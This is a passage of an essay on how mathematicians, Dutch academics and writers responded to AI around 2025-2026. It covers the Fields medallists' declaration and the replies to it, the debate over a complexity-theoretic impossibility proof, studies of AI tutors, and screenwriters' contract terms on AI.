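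Tao had been one of the best-known optimists about AI in mathematics, and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video months earlier. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement" and complained that companies were racing to build powerful AI regardless of its value to society. He was no less impressed by the machines, but he had become more worried about what their owners would do with them.

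### Gowers, Nguyen and Gans reply

Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with a story that supports the declaration. At about eleven, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says among other things that two positive cubes never add up to a third. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, these are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are both 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. He found that higher powers also end in a row of identical numbers, which for fourth powers are 24s. He did not prove the theorem, but he understood such sequences much better when a teacher later taught him about them.

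However, Gowers did not accept that solving problems is merely a means to understanding. His essay "The Two Cultures of Mathematics", written about 25 years earlier, described a range of temperaments, from mathematicians who solve problems mainly in order to understand to those who value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He leaned towards the second group and did not want to tell them, or himself, that their temperament was "wrong".

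This is a good objection to the declaration's account of what mathematicians want, because the medallists wrote as if all mathematicians shared one goal. It hardly weakens their warning about students and teaching. Gowers agreed that mathematics faced a crisis, and he worried that mathematicians might become bitterly divided.

He also tried to stop readers from dismissing his argument because of his interests, which would be an example of the genetic fallacy. OpenAI had given him free use of its models but had never paid him. His research group had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models had now succeeded without the group's insights. He thought this, if anything, gave him a reason to be against AI.

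Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the medallists' objections would "not age well". He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that people's idea of understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians first relied on geometric constructions, then on symbols, and later on proofs that used computers. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not digested, so in his view they can build on machine-checked proofs too. He compared famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge but can now be done by anyone with a satellite receiver.

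Nguyen is right that standards have changed, and that nobody understands everything they rely on. But when a mathematician uses a theorem she has not studied, she can usually find somebody who has. In November nobody could explain the Riemann proof as a whole. The comparison with longitude also assumes what the two sides dispute. Sailors wanted to know where they were and were glad to stop calculating, but the medallists held that the thinking is the purpose of mathematics. Nguyen's examples are worth checking because his employer competes to build such systems, but they are accurate enough.

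The economist Joshua Gans was puzzled that nobody was celebrating. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026), he accepted that people learn things on the way to a solution, as someone fetching a library book may notice a better one beside it. But mathematicians had offered a million dollars for the solution, when they could have spent the money on people to work towards it, and they had never excluded computers. He thought that after generations of work on the Navier–Stokes problem they must have had most of the benefit, and anyone who wanted more could still attempt it unaided. When Grigori Perelman solved another of the seven problems in 2002, nobody wrote a letter of regret, and mathematicians offered him the Fields Medal.

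Gans's best point is that if understanding was the goal, the Clay Institute's prize was an odd way to reward it. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, made a similar point in the same issue of Proofs and Prompts. He agreed with the medallists about understanding, but noted that universities had spent decades hiring people by their lists of publications. He wrote that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently.

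Gans's comparison with Perelman supports the medallists' case more than his own. Perelman's papers were terse, but experts could work through them, and several teams learned powerful new methods by spending years writing out the details. The medallists wanted mathematicians to learn from a solution in this way. Gans was also wrong that no one complained before the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, because the Leiden group had complained in June about companies announcing results through publicity.

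### The Royal Society letter and Tsimerman

On 16 September, five days after the medallists' declaration, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Sir Paul Nurse, about the risk that AI could pose to human existence. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, the Oxford mathematician Ben Green (2026) argued that mathematicians should speak up because they could see for themselves, perhaps better than other scientists, that "we should be very worried about the speed of development". He was answering people's frequent suspicion that such warnings are hype from AI companies.

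Tao supported the letter but was not eligible to sign it because he had worked with AI companies. The rule excluded people whose interests might make readers doubt them, which is sensible for an appeal that rests partly on its signatories' judgment. It doesn't exclude everyone with an interest, since a mathematician with no company ties may still fear for his job.

These Fellows feared AI because they thought it was powerful, which is the opposite of putting one's head in the sand. Their experience is good evidence that AI improved very quickly at mathematics, but less direct evidence about the danger to humanity, which also depends on what such systems would do and whether people could control them.

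Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto acted on the same fear. When a reporter asked the four new Fields medallists in July what they would do next, he answered, "I'll be starting a position at OpenAI" (Cohen, *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). Cohen reported that he was taking leave from the university. He went to work on AI safety, which he discussed in an interview for mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026). The year before, he had co-written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill nearly everyone. In September he announced an independent institute near San Francisco for mathematical work on AI safety, with himself as scientific director, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

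Tsimerman openly admitted to the kind of pride Turing had in mind. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he said that mathematicians talk about truth and beauty when they step back from the work, but that up close "you just want to win". He had retired from school competitions at sixteen after a perfect score, because he could only do worse. He expected AI to surpass mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he did not know what to do with one who wasn't keen on AI.

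He told the podcast TOE (2026) that he was grieving as he left for OpenAI, but he did not belittle the machine to protect his pride. Like Lee Sedol, he wondered whether a contest he could no longer win would be worth entering. He could also have had ordinary reasons for his decision, since OpenAI pays very well and he had already won the highest prize in his field.

### Who counts as the author

Mathematicians kept using AI while they argued about it. *The Disclosure Tax* (2026), from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that a growing number of papers included a line acknowledging AI's help, though more were probably written with it. The article describes mathematicians who used AI daily and recommended it to colleagues, but hesitated to mention it in their papers for fear of being judged.

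The Leiden rule gives credit only to humans, but at least one AI developer declined to claim human authorship for proofs its system had generated. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reproduces the company's statement of its reasons. The company's staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness, but the system had produced the arguments, and the company thought that naming humans as authors would "misrepresent" this.

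The blog Computational Complexity made another proposal in May, after the unit distance result. Its writer accepted OpenAI as an author while the model was private, but thought the model would become a tool once the company released it. A researcher who got a proof from it with a single prompt would then have to disclose this, but would not have to name OpenAI as an author. The rule would be convenient, but it wrongly makes authorship depend on whether the model has been released. If the model produced the same proof the day before its release and the day after, OpenAI would be an author only the first time.

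Authorship has normally combined finding an argument with answering for it if it turns out to be wrong. A model can now find an argument, but nobody can hold it to account for errors. The Leiden group had a sound reason to keep responsibility with people, who can correct a paper and lose their reputation over it. Their rule on credit is harder to defend when a machine has found the whole argument, because it credits either a person who did not find it or nobody at all. The group answered that AI "may obscure, but does not replace" the human labour behind a result. This is true of the human work the model was trained on, but a mathematician also learns from thousands of predecessors and still gets credit for her own proof.

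A paper could list who or what found the argument separately from who vouches for it. Mathematicians might resist that partly out of pride, but universities also hire based on papers, so a young mathematician competing for a post needs people to know which ideas were hers. Etingof and Gerovitch expect this "ownership culture" to decline, and propose that departments judge candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examinations.

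### What the mathematicians stood to lose

Some mathematicians admitted to the fear for their livelihoods that Turing had predicted. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians, "me included", feared for their jobs. He thought many recent statements confused this fear with the purpose of mathematics. In his view, people should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, but not keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working.

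The 25 medallists, though, had less reason to fear unemployment than almost anyone in the profession. Any university would want them, and one of them, Pierre Deligne, was 81. Fear for their own pay can't explain why they signed, but they may have feared for their students, whom they called, along with ideas, one of their profession's most precious resources.

Pride is a more plausible motive for them, since few people have gained more standing from hard thinking. They did not deny what the machines could do, so if pride influenced them, it probably affected which ability they chose to value. Readers in Santoro and Monin's experiment similarly rated distinctively human traits as more essential after reading about AI. But if pride was the motive, the keenest signatories should have been people who prided themselves on solving problems, which machines had learned to do. Gowers and Tsimerman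 both identified with that kind of mathematics, and neither signed. However, two people are a very small sample, and signing would have meant calling their favourite activity a mere proxy.

Turing said in 1948 that working machines would probably change people's minds, and they did. In June the Leiden group was still warning governments about hype, but by September the medallists said that AI could solve major problems. Mathematicians grew more alarmed as they came to doubt AI less. Few went as far as refusing to use it, although Etingof and Gerovitch gave a section of their paper to "AI-vegan mathematicians", who choose not to.

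The signatures can't show whether intellectuals resist AI more than other people do. Mathematicians chose whether to sign, nobody asked plumbers or nurses to sign the same text, and a signer may also use AI every day.

### Understanding as a goal before AI

Turing's remaining claim, that experts would surround their work with mystery, is the most awkward for the medallists. For decades mathematicians gave prizes for solving hard problems. When a machine began to solve them, 25 prizewinners said that solutions had only ever been a proxy for understanding. A suspicious reader could see this as the kind of excuse Turing predicted.

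Some mathematicians held this goal long before AI could threaten them. William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, set it out in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics". He argued that the measure of mathematicians' success is whether they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, and that they are not trying to fill a "production quota" of theorems. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check a great many cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed reflected people's desire for a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

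Thurston also described how he had once done to a field what the medallists feared AI would do to theirs. As a young man he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into thin layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because they thought he was solving all its interesting problems. Thurston did not believe those problems had run out. He partly blamed himself for publishing proofs that others found hard to follow and not explaining the way of thinking behind them. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he worked much harder to explain his ideas, and that field grew. He could not have invented the concern to keep machines out, since it came from the effect of his own proofs.

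However, his essay does not show that all mathematicians agreed with him. Gowers described the problem-solvers as a separate culture only a few years later, and the Clay Institute announced its prizes around the same time. The medallists defended an old and respectable view of mathematics, but presented it as the whole profession's.

Experts who talk gibberish also avoid saying what would satisfy them, but the medallists are fairly clear about it. An outsider can't see understanding directly but can look for its effects, such as whether somebody can explain the main idea of a proof in an hour's lecture, and whether students can learn it from a book or use its method on a different problem. In November the proof of the Riemann hypothesis failed these tests, although every step was correct, so the medallists' distinction between a solution and an understanding was a real one. They were vaguer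 when they wrote that without willing mathematicians, AI's ideas "would never become fully alive", since it is hard to say what would count against that claim.

A machine could also pass the tests. AI may soon turn Alpöge's 250,000 pages into a proof that a graduate student can follow, and answer the student's questions about it. That would give the medallists much of what they asked for, and a mathematician who still objected would need a reason other than understanding.

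## Academics who refuse AI in universities

In 2025, a group of Dutch academics told their universities that AI products could not do what the companies advertised, and asked for a ban on students using these products for assignments. They conceded far less than the mathematicians who signed declarations in 2026, who mostly accepted that AI could do mathematics.

### The Dutch open letter

The academics made their case in *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, an open letter of 27 June 2025 to the boards of Dutch universities and universities of applied sciences. Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, who study the mind with computer models at Radboud University in Nijmegen, head its list of 31 named academics, about half of whom worked at Radboud. The list includes a microbiologist and a professor of literature, but many of the signatories knew AI well, since a dozen had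 it in their job title or department name.

These academics made five demands. Universities should resist AI features in the software they use from companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI. They should ban AI in student assignments, just as they ban essay mills, which write students' essays for a fee. They should also stop repeating the industry's claims, protect the freedom of staff to enforce these rules, and keep scholarly discussion of AI free from industry money.

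The title opposes only uncritical adoption, but under the demands even a lecturer who had carefully examined an AI tool and approved of it would have to keep it out of her students' assignments. The signatories wanted academic freedom to enforce this ban and did not mention whether colleagues would be free to ignore it.

Nine days later an international group of teachers published *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025), rejecting "the narrative of its inevitability". Fifteen of the Dutch signatories and three others expanded the argument into a journal article, Guest, Suarez and colleagues' *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*. In February 2026 Leiden University publicised a seminar on the letter and the article. The notice included the complaint that companies bundle chatbots into software updates and that staff "have had no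 say in it". Holding a seminar does not commit the university to any of the five demands.

Some sympathetic readers hesitated to sign. In *AI Technologies in Academia*, the scientist Egon Willighagen wrote that he had thought he wanted to sign but kept getting stuck on the opening paragraphs. A counter-letter, *Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), listed a single signatory, Rune Norderhaug, but made the good point that some disabled students depend on speech-to-text or text-to-speech programs, which a broad ban on AI could take away.

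### Denial and refusal in the same letter

The signatories wrote that AI models can mimic scholarly work but are "(by construction) unconcerned with truth", so the models' output is at best accidentally true. They also called this output "divorced from human reasoning".

This is partly right. A language model first learns to predict text, and a false sentence can be as predictable as a true one. But companies train models further, for example by rewarding correct answers to problems with known solutions, so "by construction" describes only the first stage. A proof that a computer has checked line by line, like that of the Riemann hypothesis, isn't true by accident either. The complaint is stronger where nobody checks the output. Guest's web page *Critical AI* links to a 2025 magazine report about AI-invented academic papers that real journals had cited. Even a model that can prove a theorem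 may invent a reference, and a student in a hurry won't notice.

The signatories' other reasons support refusal whether or not machines think. They feared that students would lose skills, that companies would influence research and take the university's data, and that the technology would harm the environment. If anything, a machine that thinks well would be a greater danger to skills, because students would have less reason to do the work themselves.

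The signatories compared AI companies to the tobacco and petroleum industries, which also sold harmful products for profit. The comparison is a good reason to distrust what a company says about its own product, but it is not evidence that AI is harmful, and the letter gives no figures on the environment.

The signatories called the models "useless to us" and also compared them to essay mills, which stay in business because their essays pass. The two sets of reasons are consistent, because a chatbot that is useless to a scholar can still write a mediocre essay that earns a student a bare pass, and a student who submits it misses the practice and learns nothing.

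### A proof that machines cannot learn to be human

Three of the signatories had already published a much more ambitious argument in September 2024. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024) claims to prove mathematically that nobody can build a system with human-like cognition by training it on data in any realistic amount of time.

They assumed, in their opponents' favour, that human thinking is a form of computation, which implies that a program that behaves like a person could exist. They then imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, looking for such a program in ideal conditions. She has flawless examples of human behaviour and can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. Her program only has to choose a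 human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would, and her method doesn't have to succeed every time.

The proof that she will fail relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance.

1. The puzzle supplies examples, each a string of *n* binary digits with a label of 0 or 1. It also comes with a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true.
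2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable. On the standard assumption that the problems known as NP-hard have no fast solution, the time it takes grows out of all proportion as the strings get longer.
3. Suppose that Ingenia did have a fast method of learning human behaviour. Somebody could give it the puzzle's examples, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
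4. They could then test the resulting program on new examples. If it beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it kept failing over many attempts, there is almost certainly no such program.
5. That would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible. So Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

Such problems grow quickly. There are about a million strings of 20 binary digits, but more than 10³⁰ strings of 100. An everyday situation, such as a quarrel at a dinner party, would need far more than 100 digits to describe.

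Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI system built in the next few decades is at best a "decoy" that does not match human behaviour even approximately. They applied the same conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They wrote that if a system seems very human-like, its admirers have not tested it critically enough. They also criticised what they call makeism, the belief that building a mind would be enough to explain it, and quoted Herbert Simon's 1957 announcement of machines that think as an early example.

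Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a thinking machine is possible in principle, but deny that engineers could create one by training it on data. Their denial is unusual, since Mauchly denied only that the machines of his day could think, and others have denied that any machine ever could.

### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto found the flaw in the third step, where the puzzle's examples replace human behaviour. He pointed out that a method that learns human behaviour might not work on the puzzle's examples at all. The proof therefore rules out only a method that could learn from any source of data, and leaves open whether some method could learn human behaviour. Computer scientists had known since the 1980s that some patterns are too hard to learn.

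Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. Chess players make legal moves, and people rarely utter strings of random letters. By contrast, cryptographers design certain functions so that nobody can find a pattern in their output. In their proof, van Rooij and colleagues treat human behaviour as though it might be equally patternless, but they do not prove that it is.

Guerzhoy showed the problem by applying the same proof to photographs. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers use to train programs to recognise objects. If one replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet pictures", every step of the proof still holds, so no program should be able to learn to label them in a realistic time. But a neural network did learn this in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

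He also considered a possible repair to the argument, which is that some human behaviour may be impossible to learn from examples because people with pen and paper can carry out very complicated procedures. For instance, a machine could not learn to predict the coded messages of a woman who uses a secret random key. But no human could predict them either, so this would hardly count as a failure of AI. And if the examples included her work on paper, the task might become much easier.

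Guerzhoy's reply defeats the proof as it stands. It doesn't show that training on data will produce a human-like mind, and he didn't claim that it would. Van Rooij and colleagues' broader conclusion is also hard to reconcile with ordinary experience. They wrote that existing systems fail even Ingenia's low standard, which is to choose a human-like response slightly more often than chance. A chatbot that replies to "good morning" with a greeting, and to a request for a recipe with a recipe, does much better than chance. They could answer that it would fail in rarer or more complicated situations, but that would be a weaker claim and would have to be tested with experiments.

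The paper's assumptions are also clear enough that a critic without the researchers' private knowledge could find the step that fails. This is the opposite of the "well chosen gibberish" that Turing expected from experts.

### Bender's objection to the name

The American linguist Emily Bender rejects the question of whether AI thinks because, she argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In her account, John McCarthy and his colleagues chose the label in 1955 to sell a research project that covered programming languages, neural networks and several other topics, and to distance themselves from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics.

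People now use the term "AI" for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces and write text. Bender thinks that grouping them together helps companies suggest that a single flexible mind does all these things, when each system was "purpose-built". She adds that people who define AI by comparing it with human intelligence are relying on another ill-defined idea, one with roots in racial science. Cave also traces this history.

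Her advice to name the particular technology is sound. A headline such as "AI detects cancer" may lead a patient to trust a chatbot's opinion of a mole, although the program that detected the cancer was completely different. But a vague term can still cover something remarkable. The word "vehicle" covers both bicycles and submarines, which is no reason to doubt that some vehicles travel under water. Her claim that the systems are all separate was also out of date for large language models by 2026, since one model can translate a letter, write a program and prove a theorem. Whether that model thinks remains an open question, whatever people call it.

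### Four academics who say AI has arrived

Other academics reached the opposite conclusion in *Nature* in 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, wrote the article with his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include machine learning, linguistics and ethics. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they argued that large language models already have artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean strong ability across many fields at about the level of an individual human.

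They spend much of their argument rejecting requirements for intelligence that no person meets. A human can be intelligent without being right about everything or mastering every subject. Stephen Hawking could hardly move and communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so intelligence does not require an able body. People have false memories and still count as intelligent, so the four think that making things up should not disqualify a model either.

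They then considered three levels of evidence. The lowest is holding an adequate conversation. In March 2025 other researchers at San Diego had reported that the model GPT-4.5 passed for human in 73% of conversations, more often than the real humans did. The expert level includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several subjects. The four judged that the best models had reached both levels. They did not count the superhuman level, which requires revolutionary scientific discoveries and which few humans reach.

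This is a fair standard, but test results may mean less for a machine than for a person. A girl who wins a mathematics olympiad medal can almost certainly also follow a film, plan a birthday party and notice when she doesn't know something, so nobody checks. A model with the same medal might lack one of these abilities. The four say they judge machines by the evidence people use to judge each other, but that evidence works for humans partly because humans are so alike.

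The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the article shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which matters because many people use AGI to mean a machine that could do almost any job. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that the article depends on functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Salvaggio is right about that, and Jefferson would have agreed with him in 1949. But a critic who rejects functionalism has to explain what else intelligence requires and how we can tell that other people have it, which was Turing's reply to Jefferson.

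Chen and his colleagues also used Turing's explanation of why people resist their conclusion. Belkin said the subject was emotionally charged because it challenges "our standing as being uniquely intelligent", and compared it with Copernicus removing the Earth from the centre of the universe. The group described fervent denial by people who fear social upheaval as a "heads in the sand" response, and recommended "compassionate curiosity". They did not commit the genetic fallacy, because they also answered the objections with arguments. But the explanation fits van Rooij and colleagues badly, because they begin by granting that the mind is a kind of computation, which people who merely wanted comfort would hardly do.

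### Does AI make students worse at thinking?

The Dutch signatories' most important practical claim is that AI use "has been shown to hinder learning and deskill critical thought". When they wrote this in June 2025, few studies could test it. By November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford had found 52 studies in schools and universities that could measure causal effects. They concluded that the effects depend on how the AI tool is designed and used, though the evidence did not show which design features matter most.

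When students get AI to produce their work, they often learn less. Barcaui found that Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse in a surprise test. Rismanchian and colleagues studied an online mathematics course after the release of ChatGPT. They compared problems written in words, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which they couldn't. Students spent less time practising the word problems and did worse on them in supervised tests.

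Results are better when students use AI to explain material or guide their practice, but only some studies found gains, while others found no advantage over ordinary materials. Students often enjoyed learning with AI without learning more, so their approval is poor evidence that it works. None of the studies shows whether gains last beyond the short term.

Grades are not a reliable guide either. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) describes Chirikov's finding that the share of A grades at a large American university rose by about 13 percentage points. He took this as a sign that AI was replacing students' effort on unsupervised work. If he was right, the Dutch signatories had good reason to fear that universities would "rubber stamp degrees".

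Two large experiments with AI tutors then gave opposite results. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They randomly gave some classes access to an AI tutor and compared them with other classes taking the same course. Access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the middle of the class and the 36th percentile. It also reduced participation in the course's online system by 0.90 standard deviations, and grades appeared to fall more among students whose parents had not been to university. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, though the evidence for this was weaker.

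Participation fell much more than grades, which suggests that students used the tutor as a reason to skip other work. This supports the Dutch letter in a way its signatories may not have expected, since the tutor was part of the course rather than a means of cheating.

For *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), Li, Bray and colleagues asked 42 instructors to design AI tools for their own courses in applied science and mathematics, then chose at random which classes would use them straight away and which would wait a term. Some instructors built tutors that asked questions instead of giving answers, while others had students interview simulated business clients. The researchers counted only supervised exams, where students could not use AI. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the comparison of individual students and 0.26 in the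 comparison of whole classes. Participation did not change noticeably.

Li and colleagues think their result differs from Liu's because instructors who know their students designed the tools. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in subject and in how they measured learning, so the tools' design may not be the only reason. The instructors were volunteers and presumably keener on AI than most. The margin of error was also wide, with the true gain for individual students plausibly anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59. One professor said that his tool "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions" however often he changed its instructions.

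*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use the tutor freely did better than those who had to read by themselves first, which is evidence against making students struggle alone before they get help.

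The signatories were right that letting AI do assignments damages students' learning, but wrong to suggest that AI use in general does. The evidence for banning students from handing in chatbot-written essays is much stronger than the evidence for keeping AI out of teaching. There is also some support for the signatories' demand that teachers control their own classrooms, although the teachers in Li's experiment used that control to bring AI in.

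### What the academics stood to lose

The Dutch signatories did not mention their own jobs. Many of them teach or study AI and benefit from public interest in it, which weakens any suspicion Turing might have had that they were hiding a fear of losing those jobs. AI is more likely to threaten their livelihood indirectly. If employers come to believe that chatbots are earning students' degrees, they will value degrees less, and universities will find it harder to fill places. This would give both lecturers and students a selfish reason to defend standards.

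Their profession's standing is more clearly at stake. Van Rooij and colleagues complained that big technology companies dominate discussion of AI and have pushed aside the older use of computers to explain the mind, which is the researchers' own field. They also wrote that people who see themselves in these machines get "distorted and impoverished images" of human thought. Dreyfus had admitted that intelligent machines would embarrass his school of philosophy. In both cases the pride is in a discipline as much as in the human species, and Turing did not distinguish between these two kinds of pride.

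Advocates of AI have offered less flattering explanations for this refusal. The *Times Higher Education* opinion article *I was wrong. Universities don't fear AI. They fear self-reflection* contrasts universities with banks, which its writer thought had adapted better. Some readers of an earlier version of the argument had accused the writer of siding with "extractive digital oligarchies".

The 31 Dutch academics chose to sign a protest, and the 42 instructors in Li's experiment chose to build AI into their courses. Because both groups volunteered, they do not show what academics as a whole think or do about AI, or how many use it themselves. Still, the two groups show that people with the same kind of job, and presumably much the same pride in thinking, can reach opposite decisions about AI.

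## Writers and the fear of replacement

Writers are a good test of Turing's explanation that intellectuals resist thinking machines because they fear for their livelihoods. Large language models produce text, which is what writers sell, and many writers are paid by the piece. A freelance copywriter loses her fee as soon as a client uses a chatbot instead, whereas a university keeps paying its lecturers when students get their essays from one. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly because they feared losing work to AI.

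### The screenwriters' strike

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), a pair of unions for film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier. The strike lasted 148 days, and the law firm DLA Piper (2023) reported that writers could return to work on 27 September. AI was only one of the causes. Studios were already "piling more work onto fewer writers", according to the Guild's magazine, Written By, and the writers saw AI as a further threat.

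The Guild's AI demands depended on two terms in its contract. Literary material is what a writer produces for a studio, such as a script. Source material is an existing work that the writer adapts, such as a novel. Writers often earn less for an adaptation than for original work. Until 2026, a television writer whose episode drew on source material got about two-thirds of the full fixed payment for reuse, according to the WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*.

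Suppose a producer has a chatbot write a poor screenplay, then hires a writer to fix it. If the chatbot's draft counts as a script, the producer can pay her for just a rewrite, even if she replaces every line. John August, a screenwriter who was on the Writers Guild of America's negotiating committee, explained in *My history with AI* (2023) that the Guild wanted AI output to count as neither literary nor source material. He said it also wanted to stop anyone from feeding writers' scripts into a machine to produce new versions.

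The Guild won most of this. Under the 2023 contract, which the WGA summarises on its website, AI cannot write or rewrite literary material, and its output cannot count as source material. The woman in the example would therefore be the screenplay's first writer, and the Guild's advice to members describes almost the same case. A studio must tell a writer if it gives her AI-generated material. She may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require her to. The two sides did not settle whether companies may train AI on writers' work, and the Guild kept only the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids it.

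These terms protect the pay and credit of writers a studio hires, but they don't require the studio to hire any. The staffing rules in the same contract do more to protect jobs. For instance, a series of seven to twelve episodes must have at least five writers, unless one person writes every episode.

The Guild's terms state that AI is not a writer. The Guild and the studios were agreeing on whom to pay, and parties to a contract can define a word however they like, so the wording need not be denial. It resembles Wolfe Mays's argument from the dictionary, but Mays was making a claim about machines. Some writers went further than the contract. LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* quotes one who said that "AI generated work is not creative work", though the contract doesn't depend on his being right. The Guild also told the studios exactly what it wanted,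 rather than talking gibberish as Turing had expected threatened experts to do.

### The 2026 contract

In April 2026 the Guild and the studios reached a surprise agreement after about three weeks of talks, Fortune (2026) reported. The new contract keeps the 2023 AI terms and adds one. A studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must now notify the Guild in writing. The Guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the studio doesn't have to agree to pay.

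Health insurance mattered more in these talks. In its summary of the deal, the WGA said its health fund was under strain from rising medical costs and an "industry contraction" that had reduced the number of jobs. It did not name AI as a cause of the contraction. The negotiators accepted a four-year contract in return for higher contributions to the fund, so the AI provisions run until May 2030. Four years is longer than ChatGPT had existed when the contract began. Writers who expected a machine to replace them within that time would have been unlikely to agree to this unless they badly needed the insurance, which many did.

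### What novelists expect

Novelists usually negotiate alone, and many of them are pessimistic. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes a survey that the researcher Clementine Collett published in November 2025. Between February and May that year she questioned 258 published novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 other people in fiction publishing. Of the novelists, 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, 39% said it had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to do so in future.

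The 51% figure does not show that most British novelists expect replacement. Even if Collett had picked the 258 novelists at random, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. People who worry about AI are also more likely to answer a survey about it. Nine in ten of these novelists had traditional publishers, so the survey provides little evidence about authors who publish their own books and compete most directly with AI.

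Much of the lost income came from work other than novels. The median British author earned only £7,000 in 2022, and Collett found that many novelists depend on other work, such as copywriting and translation, which was "rapidly drying up", so they can lose their living to AI even if they keep their readers. Translators reported losses even earlier. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36% of translators in a January 2024 Society of Authors survey said they had already lost work to AI. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* adds that 43% of literary translators said their earnings had fallen.

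In Collett's figures, 97% of the novelists felt extremely negative about AI writing whole novels, but only 85% expected to lose income. So at least 12% objected strongly without expecting to lose money, and fear for their own livelihoods can't be their reason. A third of the novelists used AI themselves, mainly for tasks such as looking things up, so the objection didn't always extend to AI in general.

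### A blind test of human and AI prose

Whether writers are right to worry depends partly on whether machines can write anything people want to read. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with three AI models. They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Writers and models got the same instructions, which included twenty samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the passage.

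The same 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared the passages in pairs, one written by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. In one task they chose the better-written passage, and in another they also saw what the real author had written and chose the closer imitation. The writers never judged their own work.

The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of a single author. They did this separately for 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had a model describe what happens in each one, and trained GPT-4o to produce the excerpt from the description. They left out the passages that the writers had to imitate, so that GPT-4o could not have memorized them.

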